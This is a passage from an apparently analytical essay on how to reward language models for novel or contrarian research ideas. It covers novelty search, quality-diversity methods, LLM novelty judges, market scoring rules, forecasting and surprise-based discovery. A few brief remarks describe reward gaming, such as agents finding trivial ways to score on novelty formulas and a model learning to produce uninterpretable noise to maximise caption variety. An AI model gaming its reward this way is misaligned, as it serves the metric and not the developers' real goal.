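Novelty search had two advantages in the maze that are rare in research. Each attempt took little compute, and the program could check whether the robot had reached the goal. When novelty search solved the hard maze, it took about 35,000 attempts on average. The same number of nanoGPT runs like those of Si and colleagues would take about 117,000 GPU-hours.

A common objection is that novelty search only works when there are few possible behaviours and someone has chosen a good way to describe them. The maze with two missing walls supports this. Robots could leave through the gaps and count as novel just by driving off in slightly different directions, without learning anything about mazes. However, rewarding closeness to the goal did no better there, so the result is not a reason to return to goal-based rewards.

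The number of possible behaviours may matter less than the objection suggests. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its position at 200 moments, using 400 numbers instead of two, novelty search still reliably solved the enclosed maze. A robot in an enclosed maze can only reach new places by steering around walls, so rewarding novelty also rewards learning to steer. The choice of description mattered more. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, success fell to 11 runs in 40, because places in quite different parts of the maze can be the same distance from the goal.

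A language model that proposes research is in a position similar to that of the robot in the maze without walls. It can always produce an unfamiliar proposal by changing the organism, the dataset or the theory, and it can propose ideas that could not work. The original method ran the robot and measured the novelty of what it did, whereas a novelty reward for research proposals usually measures the novelty of a text before anyone has run an experiment. If a developer ran the experiments and rewarded new kinds of results instead, the limits of what can physically happen would constrain the search somewhat, as walls do in a maze, but this would be as expensive as any other reward based on experiments.

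### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods are a compromise between seeking novelty and seeking good results. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best solution found so far whose features fall within that cell. The program repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of its solution and tests the result. The new solution goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one.

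A mediocre solution can therefore survive if it differs from everything else, but it must compete with similar solutions. This should help prevent the kind of diversity collapse that Si and colleagues saw. Earle and colleagues report that adding quality-diversity exploration also helps evolution recreate Picbreeder images.

In the earlier example, if the grid puts the popular idea A in one cell and the unpopular ideas B and C in another, B no longer has to beat A. If an experiment provides the score, B beats C by 0.8 to 0.1 and takes the cell. But if the score is the field's estimate, B and C are tied at 0.2, and whichever arrived first stays. So MAP-Elites can protect unpopular ideas from popular ones, but it still needs a score that contains some of *U* to find the good ones. Somebody also has to choose the grid's features, and an unexpected idea may differ from the others in ways the grid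 doesn't record.

### Novel, learnable and still dull

A system that keeps producing new and interesting things without end is open-ended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define this more exactly, from the point of view of an observer who tries to predict what the system will produce. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

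- **Novelty:** for any fixed *t* and any later item *T*, there is a still later item *T*′ that is harder to predict, so ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- **Learnability:** seeing more items always helps, so ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

The second condition excludes noise. If a television keeps switching to random channels, each one surprises the viewer, but past channels never help to predict the next. The Go program AlphaGo met both conditions for human experts, who found its moves improbable but could study them and improve.

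Learnability doesn't make a discovery true or useful. An invented chemistry with consistent but false laws could be both novel and learnable to a reader who never ran an experiment. Learnable novelty can also be dull. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that endlessly learns to arrange silverware in slightly new ways. They argue that formulas for novelty or interest keep failing because agents find trivial ways to score well. They instead ask a language model what is interesting, since it has read a great deal of what people find interesting or boring.

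OMNI chooses practice tasks for an agent in a simple game similar to Minecraft. It gives more weight to tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. It then uses GPT-3 to predict which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, and multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. Agents learned more with OMNI than when they practised tasks chosen at random or only by changes in their success rate.

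The language model's judgment strongly influences which tasks the agent practises. If the agent made equal progress on every interesting and boring task, boring ones would take up 86% of its practice without the filter and about 0.6% with it. The filter helps when the model is right, but the agent would hardly ever practise a valuable task that the model had called boring. We can't tell from the experiment how often that would happen in research, because the researchers had decided which tasks were interesting and the boring ones were obvious repeats.

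Later systems let models judge tasks or pictures that nobody had listed in advance. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) uses a language model to invent new tasks and write the code for them. It then compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting.

Earle and colleagues gave models even more freedom by replacing Picbreeder's users with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can interpret images. In each session, the model chose parents from 15 pictures in each of 20 generations, then published one picture for later sessions to build on. After 2,000 sessions, its pictures scored 0.614 for visual variety, compared with 0.681 for the human archive and 0.612 for random choices. The model often published dozens of near-copies. Adding random choices made the pictures more varied, but the model still kept branching from the same few favourites, a habit the researchers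 call "stubborn favoritism". The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily explore better.

The researchers then gave the model up to 1,000 different personalities. Visual variety rose to 0.665, and a similar measure based on written captions reached 0.734, slightly above the human archive's 0.730. But 10% to 20% of the pictures in the archives with many personalities were noisy patterns that people could not interpret, and these scored especially high on caption variety. An AI trained to maximize caption variety could learn to produce more of them.

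### Whose interest does the judge represent?

Asking a language model what is interesting should remove a lot of noise, but it may also bring consensus back into the reward. OMNI works because the model has learned human opinions about what is worth doing, and in research those opinions are close to *C*.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compared language models' judgements with those of mathematicians. The main data came from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Gangloff treated a theorem as interesting if contributors had marked it as a main result, if it appeared on a list such as "100 theorems", or if it had a name. An openly available model with 32 billion parameters then rated theorems. Gangloff also built a simple statistical model from measurable features, such as proof length and the number of earlier results used.

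When the language model could see the proofs, it did about as well as the statistical model on marked and named theorems and somewhat better on the lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to the language model's knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. A single set of weights on the features kept 91% to 99% of the predictive signal for each of the three ways of singling out theorems. So interest in mathematics looks more like a shared standard than a collection of personal tastes, although individual authors had small, stable preferences.

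The judge did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on older ones, and it could weakly predict which results later papers would cite, so it was probably not just recalling famous results. But all of these tests measure agreement with what mathematicians chose, so they can't show whether a judge would identify an interesting theorem that mathematicians had overlooked.

The results for definitions are more discouraging. A new direction in mathematics often starts with a new concept, and Mathlib's contributors mark some definitions as the main ones. The language model ranked a main definition above an ordinary one in only about 55% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking definitions by how much later work used them did better, at about 68%, but that information isn't available when a definition is new. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system keep new definitions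 provisionally and judge them by their use.

One could also define interest without relying on anyone's opinion. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) treats something as interesting if it is likely to lead to better compression, meaning shorter descriptions of what a system knows. It argues that past progress in compression can help predict future breakthroughs of this kind. But such a measure might favour directions already progressing over those that nobody has started.

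### Can language models recognise novelty?

A developer who rewards ideas only for being new, and not for being interesting, still needs a way to judge how new each idea is. Developers usually use a language model for this. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tested how well six models judge novelty.

Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* uses 154 novel and 145 less novel ideas from submissions to ICLR 2026. A submission counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its ratings were in the top tenth of its area. The less novel submissions met the opposite conditions. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas, given only the name of a research area, and assumed that these were less novel than the top papers. An expert checked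 30 pairs of human and AI ideas, most of which the best LLM judge had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time.

The models' verdicts depended heavily on the wording of the question. With one prompt, the judge had to identify which of two ideas conference reviewers had found novel and which they had not. With another, it had to pick the novel idea without any mention of reviewers. On pairs of human and AI-written ideas, switching from the first prompt to the second lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Evenly split votes counted as errors, so part of the drop may have come from ties. The effects of wording varied by model, and a prompt that improved one model's accuracy could reduce another's.

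More elaborate methods didn't reliably improve the judging. Two systems built specifically to assess novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt. Giving the judges related papers improved some of them but could also mislead them. In one case, a judge had agreed with reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel, but it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing concepts after it was given separate papers about each one. This kind of mistake is especially unfortunate because Uzzi and colleagues found that papers adding an unusual combination to otherwise familiar work are the most likely to become hits.

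These judges are older than today's best models, which may be more consistent. The test was also easier than judging contrarian work, because Sternlicht and colleagues kept only papers that reviewers agreed on, from the top and bottom of the ratings. A developer training an AI would normally keep the judge's prompt fixed, which would stop the verdicts from changing in this way, but the AI would then learn whatever that prompt happens to favour. Another reasonable prompt might have trained it to prefer the opposite idea in many pairs.

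Language models also overrate the novelty of questions written by other language models. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) built a benchmark, RQ-Bench, from 746 computer science papers. They reconstructed the research questions behind each paper, then gave language models the earlier work that inspired the paper and asked them to write five questions of their own. For 50 cases, two experts and two language models judged whether the original question or the best of five from GPT-5.5 was less obvious. The experts did not know which question was which.

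| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed on only 60% of cases, so their verdicts aren't a precise standard either, but both leaned the opposite way from the models. They complained that many generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to the papers the model had been given. Sinhahajari and colleagues tried to detect this by converting the texts into lists of numbers and measuring their similarity. The authors' questions were more similar to the earlier papers than the generated ones were. A novelty search that rewarded distance from the earlier papers would therefore have favored the generated questions, although the experts found them narrower.

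Numerical ratings can also miss the extremes. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) asked six models to rate the novelty of machine-learning ideas from 1 to 5. The models mostly chose 3 or 4 and almost never correctly identified a 1 or a 5, although their written reasons often resembled those of human experts. Suppose four ideas deserve scores of 1, 3, 4 and 5, but a judge gives them 3, 3, 4 and 4. The correct scores would produce GRPO advantages of −1.52, −0.17, +0.51 and +1.18, while the judge's scores produce −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training on the judge's scores would therefore not favour the most original idea over a moderately original one.

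Schopf and colleagues recovered some of the lost information from inside the models. They trained a simple classifier to predict the human score from the numbers that represent each model's internal state at the end of its reasoning. The model then explained the predicted score. This approach performed an average of 22.30% better than the best competing method, but its best result was only 25.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to all five scores. It makes a judge more likely to call an idea highly novel or not novel at all, but the judge is still often wrong.

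### Training a model to depart from the literature

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write more original research proposals. "Night science" is the loose, intuitive part of research, as opposed to the orderly testing of hypotheses. The model receives only the title of a project that the US National Science Foundation funded, and takes up to five actions. It can search for papers, simulate a debate between researchers, challenge an assumption, write a draft or stop. It also chooses how adventurous to be. For instance, it can challenge a detail of the proposal or a belief that the entire field holds.

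A language model then scores the finished proposal for precedence (distance from earlier work), feasibility and relevance to the title. The reward is the plain average,

*R* = (precedence + feasibility + relevance) / 3.

A plan's feasibility score is that of its least feasible phase, so one impossible step lowers the score of the whole proposal. Kargupta and colleagues used GRPO with this reward on 4,414 project titles. In another version, half of the reward came from the intermediate steps, based on how far each one opened a new direction and contributed to the final proposal.

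To test the models, they compared each proposal with a reference that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from the real project's abstract, outcomes and papers. GPT-5.1 also looked up the closest earlier paper to each, then judged whether the proposal or the reference was more original. The citation predictions came from Scientific Judge, the model Tong and colleagues trained. The last column shows how evenly the proposals covered seven kinds of research idea, with a maximum of 1.

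| Model | More original than the reference | More predicted citations than the reference | Range of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.79 |
| Night Science 8B | 56.3% | 29.9% | 0.94 |
| Night Science 8B, with rewards for steps | 61.6% | 26.2% | 0.85 |
| Night Science 14B | 68.7% | 33.2% | – |

Training clearly changed what the models proposed. Randomness can't explain the gain, because a version that could vary only the temperature, not how it carried out each action, reached just 19.8% for originality after similar training. The broader range of ideas is also encouraging after the collapse under experimental rewards. But there is little evidence that the original proposals were good, because nobody carried them out. Two people who checked some of the comparisons agreed with the originality judge on 72.4% of them.

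Rewarding the steps made proposals more original but lowered their predicted citations and narrowed their range. With fewer than 500 test titles, the drop of 3.7 points in predicted citations could easily be due to chance. If the drop was real, the proposals may have become worse or only less popular, and a citation predictor can't distinguish the two. One proposal from this version was to insert deliberate errors into online video lectures for students to find. Kargupta and colleagues considered the idea distinctive, but the proposal contained numerical claims that nobody could verify.

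### What a novelty bonus can do

Even with a perfect judge, a novelty reward has the same weakness as a reward for unpopularity. Suppose a developer sets the reward to the field's estimate plus a bonus *b* for novel ideas. The model still prefers the familiar idea A if *b* is below 0.4 and prefers B and C equally if *b* is above 0.4, so no value of *b* leads it to choose B over C. Adding feasibility to the reward would help only if C were less feasible than B, and a perfectly feasible project can still be worthless. Experts gave low ratings to AI proposals with no human counterpart, which also suggests that most departures from what researchers do are more like C than B.

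A novelty bonus is more useful for getting a model to write unpopular ideas in the first place. If the model writes an idea once in a thousand tries, a bonus that made it ten times as common would raise the chance of seeing it in a group of 16 from 1.6% to about 15%. A reward based on real results could then reinforce the good ideas. But the bonus would make ideas like C more common too. With nine Cs for every B, the developer would have to test ten unpopular ideas, on average, to find one worth pursuing.

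## Can a model be rewarded for being right where the field is wrong?

A model can be rewarded for being right where the field is wrong if somebody records what the field expects and later finds out what happened. Economists who study forecasting have a rule that rewards disagreement only when it brings the forecast closer to the truth, unlike a novelty bonus, which rewards every departure from the field, good or bad.

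### Improving on the crowd's forecast

A scoring rule sets a forecaster's reward from the probability they gave an event and whether it happened. The rule is proper if forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, built a market from proper scoring rules. The market displays a current probability, and anyone may replace it with their own. Once the outcome is known, they receive the score of their forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. Hanson calls this a market scoring rule.

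Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, favours a version based on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If the crowd's probability is *c* and a forecaster moves it to *p*, the forecaster earns

ln(*p*/*c*) if the event happens, and

ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*)) if it does not.

A forecaster who agrees with the crowd earns nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A second forecaster who repeats the first one's number also earns nothing, so the sponsor doesn't pay for the same information twice, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes.

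Suppose the crowd gives an idea a 10% chance of working and a forecaster says 30%. The forecaster gains 1.10 if the idea works and loses 0.25 if it fails. If the true chance is 30%, the average reward is 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about +0.15. If the true chance is 10%, as the crowd believes, the average is about −0.12. The table shows other forecasts.

| Forecast | Average reward if the true chance is 30% | Average reward if the true chance is 10% |
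|---|---|---|
| 10% (agrees with the crowd) | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | +0.13 | −0.04 |
| 30% | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| 60% | −0.03 | −0.55 |

A forecaster who moves only part of the way from the crowd's forecast towards the truth still gains, but one who correctly judges the crowd too pessimistic can lose by overestimating how far off it is.

If we treat the values of the earlier ideas A, B and C as chances of success, a forecaster who knew the true chances would earn an average of 0 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.04 for C, so this reward ranks B first. If a model can't distinguish Bs from Cs and has only the information that nine in ten unpopular ideas are Cs, its honest forecast for each unpopular idea is 17%, against the field's 20%. It earns about 0.003, so unpopularity alone earns almost no reward.

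Subtracting the crowd's score from the reward has no effect if the model only answers questions that somebody else picked. When GRPO compares several forecasts for one question, the crowd's forecast *c* and the outcome are the same for all of them, so the subtraction shifts every reward by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. The model would be learning ordinary accuracy. The subtraction matters once the model also chooses the idea, because the reward is then highest for ideas whose outcomes the model can predict better than the field can.

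The rule can reward a forecaster for identifying overrated ideas. If the field gives an idea a 60% chance and the true chance is 20%, a forecaster who knows this earns 0.33 on average, though nobody should pursue the idea. A developer who wants research directions would have to reward only forecasts above the crowd's. The rule also ignores how much a success is worth, so the developer would need to ask about large successes separately.

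### Finding a crowd and an outcome

For elections and other public events, prediction markets supply both numbers, and developers already train models on them. *AlphaBet* (2026), for example, rewards a forecasting agent with the negative Brier score, a proper scoring rule based on the forecast's squared error.

Research has fewer such markets. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2016) described plans for SciCast, which was to carry about 1,000 questions on science and technology at a time. Surveys are another source of *c*. In Bao and colleagues' study, for example, scientists rated how likely each AI-written hypothesis was to be true. A reward model trained on such ratings would be a cheaper source. Its closeness to consensus makes it a poor reward for contrarian research but is what the developer wants in a source of *c*.

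Errors in this estimate would seriously distort the reward. If the field gives an idea a 30% chance and is right, but the imitation's estimate is 10%, a model can earn 0.15 on average just by repeating the field's opinion.

To reward a model for being right where the field is wrong, the outcome used to score it has to come from somewhere other than the crowd. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), GRPO trained models to match prices on the prediction market Polymarket. Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all improved and then levelled off at about the same point. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only on market predictions will find it hard to surpass the market, and recommends using outcomes as well. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes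 the choice between outcomes and market prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. A single outcome is noisy, while a market price is steadier but includes the crowd's mistakes. A contrarian model can tolerate noise more easily than bias, because it needs to learn where the crowd is wrong.

Hanson assumes that people can later verify each outcome with little controversy. That is reasonable when the question is whether a method beats a baseline on three benchmarks, but not when it is whether a research direction is promising. *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022) proposes settling scientific questions by later expert consensus, with larger rewards when forecasters had disagreed widely and the experts later agree. Like a citation count taken years later, this would reward someone who predicted what the field would come to believe,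 but it would count a true claim as false for as long as the field rejected it.

### Predicting which idea works better

Machine learning has plenty of outcomes that don't depend on opinion, because papers report benchmark scores. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas from conference papers won on more benchmarks. They trained it on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that searched for related papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs contained at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The system was right on 77% of the test pairs, up from about 52% before the training.

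Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 language-processing researchers to judge 45 of the harder pairs, with five researchers for each pair. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the system was right on 64.4%. Counting only the best researcher for each topic, chosen using the correct answers, raised the human accuracy only to 60.0%.

A reward for correct disagreement depends on how the system did on the pairs that the experts got wrong, which the paper doesn't report. The majority of experts was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29, so the system must have been right on at least seven (30%) of the 23 that the experts missed, and may have been right on all of them. Since each pair has only two possible answers, the totals also imply that the system was right at least 59% of the time when it and the experts differed. With so few pairs, some of the system's lead could be luck.

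There was also little consensus to overturn. Each expert agreed with the majority on about 75% of pairs, and five people answering by coin toss would each agree with their majority 69% of the time. The experts mostly didn't know the answers, which is different from being confidently wrong. One of Wen and colleagues' robustness tests comes closer to the contrarian's problem, because it used pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea did worse. This complexity often misled the experts, but not the system.

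The system did worse on unpublished ideas. It was right in 63.6% of 33 comparisons between new ideas and existing methods, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Researchers had spent an average of 103.4 hours carrying out each new idea.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained much smaller models on a similar task. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and asked the models which idea in each pair scored higher on a particular benchmark. One version of their 8-billion-parameter model learned only to name the winner, while another, trained with a variant of GRPO, wrote out its reasoning first. As in Tong and colleagues' tests, an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea whichever one was shown first.

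| Test pairs | Names the winner only | Reasons first | GPT-5, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 869 pairs from language-processing leaderboards | 77.1% | 71.4% | 61.1% |
| 705 pairs from other areas, with papers from 2024 onwards | 45.7% | 49.1% | 46.0% |
| Wen and colleagues' test pairs | 63.4% | 67.5% | – |

The ideas in the first row come from the same years as the training ideas, so that test doesn't require predicting the future. In the second row, where both the subject and the period change, the trained models have almost no lead over GPT-5. In its written reasoning, the version in the table often gave superficial reasons, such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Mule and colleagues did not compare their models with human experts, so their results can't show how the models do where experts are wrong.

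*Do Your Own Research* (2026), a paper on forecasting public events, gives separate results for 104 questions on which the market price was between 30% and 70%. The trained model's lead over other models was larger on these questions. Research forecasting could use a similar breakdown, but a price near 50% means the crowd was undecided. Testing whether a model can be right when the crowd is wrong would require questions on which the crowd gave an outcome a 10% chance and it happened, or a 90% chance and it didn't.

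Newer models can forecast experiments without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose and carry out 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then asked five models to predict the resulting scores (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*). The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in outcomes. They stress that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

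Any forecaster with incomplete knowledge will underestimate the most extreme results, because some of their causes can't be foreseen. But the same figures also imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 standard deviations, so its forecasts were a little too bold. The table of rewards above shows that boldness can turn a correct disagreement into a loss.

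Access to unpublished results may help more than a better forecaster. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the records of earlier experiments in the same setting. The average rank correlation between its predictions and the actual gains rose from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other settings also helped, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test. A laboratory's private records are therefore a plausible source of *U*, since the rest of the field hasn't seen them. But they take a lot of compute to produce. The study's 2,653 records took 171,862 GPU-hours, or about 65 each.

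### Searching for surprises

AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, needs no estimate of the field's opinion. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, reward it for results that change a language model's own beliefs. The system receives a dataset but no question, and repeats these steps:

1. A language model proposes an analysis of the data and a hypothesis about the result.
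2. The system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, and counts the answers.
3. The model writes and runs the code for the analysis.
4. The system asks another 30 times, this time including the results in the prompt.

Asking repeatedly turns yes-or-no answers into a degree of belief. If *k* of the *n* answers before the experiment are "true", the system represents the belief as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1:

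before: Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*).

It then adds the second set of answers, of which *m* are "true":

after: Beta(1 + *k* + *m*, 1 + 2*n* − *k* − *m*).

Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two curves, which measures how far the second has moved from the first:

surprise = average of ln(after/before), weighted by the "after" curve.

Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the experiment and 3 times out of 30 afterwards. The mean belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45, and the surprise is about 7.6. The system counts a result as surprising only if the mean crosses 0.5. If the model had answered "true" 9 times afterwards, the mean would have stopped at 0.55 and the result would have earned no reward.

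A tree search uses these results to decide what to test next. Each hypothesis is a node, and follow-up hypotheses branch off from it. To choose a branch, the system calculates

(share of surprising results in the branch) + *C* × √(2 ln *N*ₚ / *N*),

where *N* is the number of visits to the branch, *N*ₚ is the number of visits to its parent, and *C* is here a constant that sets how much to explore. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches the search has rarely visited. The reward steers the search but does not train the model.

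With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, this search found 5% to 29% more results that surprised the model than other strategies did. Agarwal and colleagues then asked people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject to judge the findings. About 67% of the results that surprised the model also surprised these people, compared with 11% when the system instead searched for hypotheses that the model called surprising. So measuring a change in the model's belief worked much better than asking the model what was surprising. However, people rated the findings about equally interesting and useful whichever reward guided the search.

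The surprises came more often from data contradicting a hypothesis the model had believed than from data supporting one it had doubted. This could partly make up for how rarely language models propose null hypotheses, because a failed positive hypothesis can lead to the same discovery.

### Surprises that earlier results had already explained

The original system asked the model for its initial belief without telling it what the search had already found. Suppose the system discovers that a fish species evolves faster in warm rivers, then tests the same claim in neighbouring rivers. It may count the second result as a new surprise, although anyone who had read the first would have expected it.

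Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how much this inflates the count. Before asking for the initial belief, they showed the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. This removed 53.5% of the surprises but created some new ones, so the total fell by about 37.5%. Experts in each field also thought that earlier findings largely implied 30% of the surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 25% in social science.

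To fix this, Agarwal and colleagues rewarded only surprises that remained after the update, but the search found almost the same number of such surprises as before. The reward affected which branch the system chose, but within a branch the system still picked at random from hypotheses the model had already written.

Changing that choice did help. The new version skips a hypothesis if earlier results already shift the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, prioritises hypotheses unlike those it has tested, and removes near-duplicates. Together with the updated reward, these changes produced 30.6% more of the remaining surprises, or about 41 per run. About half the gain came from removing duplicates. As with GRPO and rare ideas, a better reward has little effect if the system seldom tests the ideas that reward would score highly.

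### Whose surprise?

The market scoring rule rewards a model for predicting well, whereas a surprise reward rewards it for predicting poorly. This difference matters most for contrarian bets. The table compares the two rewards for a hypothesis that turns out to be true.

| Field's belief before | Model's belief before | Market scoring reward | Does the result surprise the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
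| 10% | 90% | +2.20 | No |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | Yes |
| 90% | 10% | −2.20 | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | No |

The first row is a successful contrarian bet, and AutoDiscovery would not reward it. The second row is a real discovery, but the model did not expect it. In the third row, the model is surprised by something the field already knew.

The human ratings only partly close this gap. Agarwal and colleagues recruited the raters online, and the raters typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Those who knew the subject well found 62% of the findings surprising, close to the overall figure, but even they may not represent the specialists whose consensus a contrarian would have to beat. A developer could replace the model's initial belief with an estimate of the field's, but AutoDiscovery would then need *c*.

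Noise can also look like a discovery. Suppose 400 of the 500 hypotheses for a dataset are false, the model rightly doubts them, and each has a 5% chance of appearing true by luck. The search would record about 20 false surprises and then explore those branches further. Checkers judged 98% of a sample of AutoDiscovery's analyses to be faithful to their plans, but a correct analysis can still find a pattern that would not appear in new data. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose machine-learning experiments, re-ran 24 experiments nine times each to measure such luck. It estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, compared with 0.561 for someone who always predicted the best score so far. Unlike a search for surprises, the market scoring rule does not, on average, reward luck that nobody can predict.

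### Ideas that nobody tested

Both rewards need outcomes, and outcomes exist mainly for ideas that somebody thought worth testing. Wen's and Mule's pairs all come from papers, so each idea had at least one supporter who worked on it. The ideas a field dismisses most firmly are the least likely to appear in such data.

Training only on tested ideas can mislead a model about unpopular ideas in general. Suppose there are 1,000 unpopular ideas, of which 100 would work, and researchers with good instincts test 50 that would work and 50 that wouldn't. A model trained on the results learns that unpopular ideas work half the time, but only 50 of the 900 untested ideas (5.6%) would work. If the field assigns each of these a 10% chance and the model assigns 50%, the model would lose an average of 0.47 per idea under the market scoring rule. Nobody would notice, because untested ideas aren't scored.

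The developer could pay to test a random sample of unpopular ideas. In the example with *c* at 10% and *p* at 30%, a forecaster who was right would need about 65 settled bets before the average gain was typically two standard errors above zero. At the 103.4 hours per idea that Wen and colleagues report, settling those bets would take one person more than three years of full-time work. Small pilot experiments would take less time, but a pilot can fail even when the idea is good.

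## Would many models with different bets do better than one contrarian?

A group of models could spread its bets over several unpopular ideas, so that no model has to know in advance which one is good. The earlier pool has nine ideas like C, worth 0.1 each, for every idea like B, worth 0.8. A lone contrarian that can't tell them apart gets 0.17 on average. Ten models that each test a different one of these ten ideas are certain to test B. If only the best result counts, the group gets 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 from the popular idea A.

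This takes ten projects instead of one, and somebody has to recognise the best result. The models must also choose different ideas. If the ten picked at random without coordinating, there would be only a 65% chance that at least one picked B. If their choices were so alike that they amounted to three independent picks, the chance would fall to 27%.

### Dividing researchers between theories

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher asked how a human community should divide its researchers between a likely theory and an unlikely one. If they all have the same evidence and each works on the theory that seems most probable, they all work on the same one. The community may do better if some of them work on a theory they think is probably false.

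Suppose there are ten researchers, the likely theory has a 70% chance of being true, and otherwise the unlikely one is true. Each researcher who works on the true theory has an independent 40% chance of establishing it. With *n* researchers on the likely theory, the community's chance of success is

0.7 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰⁻ⁿ).

| Researchers on the likely theory | Researchers on the unlikely theory | Chance of success |
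|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 69.6% |
| 9 | 1 | 81.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 88.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 92.2% |

The first researcher to switch adds almost 12 percentage points, and the next three together add about the same amount. Everyone in the example agrees on the odds, and the four researchers on the unlikely theory work on it only because six others already cover the likely one. A community can therefore put effort into unpopular directions even if none of its members has any information about *U*.

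Kitcher argued that a seemingly unscientific motive, the desire for credit, can produce this division. Suppose one researcher gets all the credit for establishing the true theory, and everyone working on it is equally likely to be that person. With nine researchers on the likely theory, each can expect 0.077 of a prize, while one who moved to the unlikely theory could expect 0.096. Researchers keep moving until eight remain on the likely theory, which gives the community an 88.0% chance of success.

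In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Michael Strevens (2003) gave a similar explanation for science's custom of crediting only the first discoverer. The custom directs effort efficiently when a second discovery of the same thing adds little. But developers usually reward each AI agent for its own success, regardless of how many others succeed. Under that scheme, each agent in the example would expect a reward of 0.28 from the likely theory and 0.12 from the unlikely one, so all ten would choose the likely theory.

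Both models assume that researchers know each theory's chances and how many people are working on it. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011), Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg weakened these assumptions in simulations and found that the results did not hold up and, under some conditions, were reversed. A developer could tell AI agents what the others are working on, but the theories' chances would still be a guess.

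### Keeping a minority view alive

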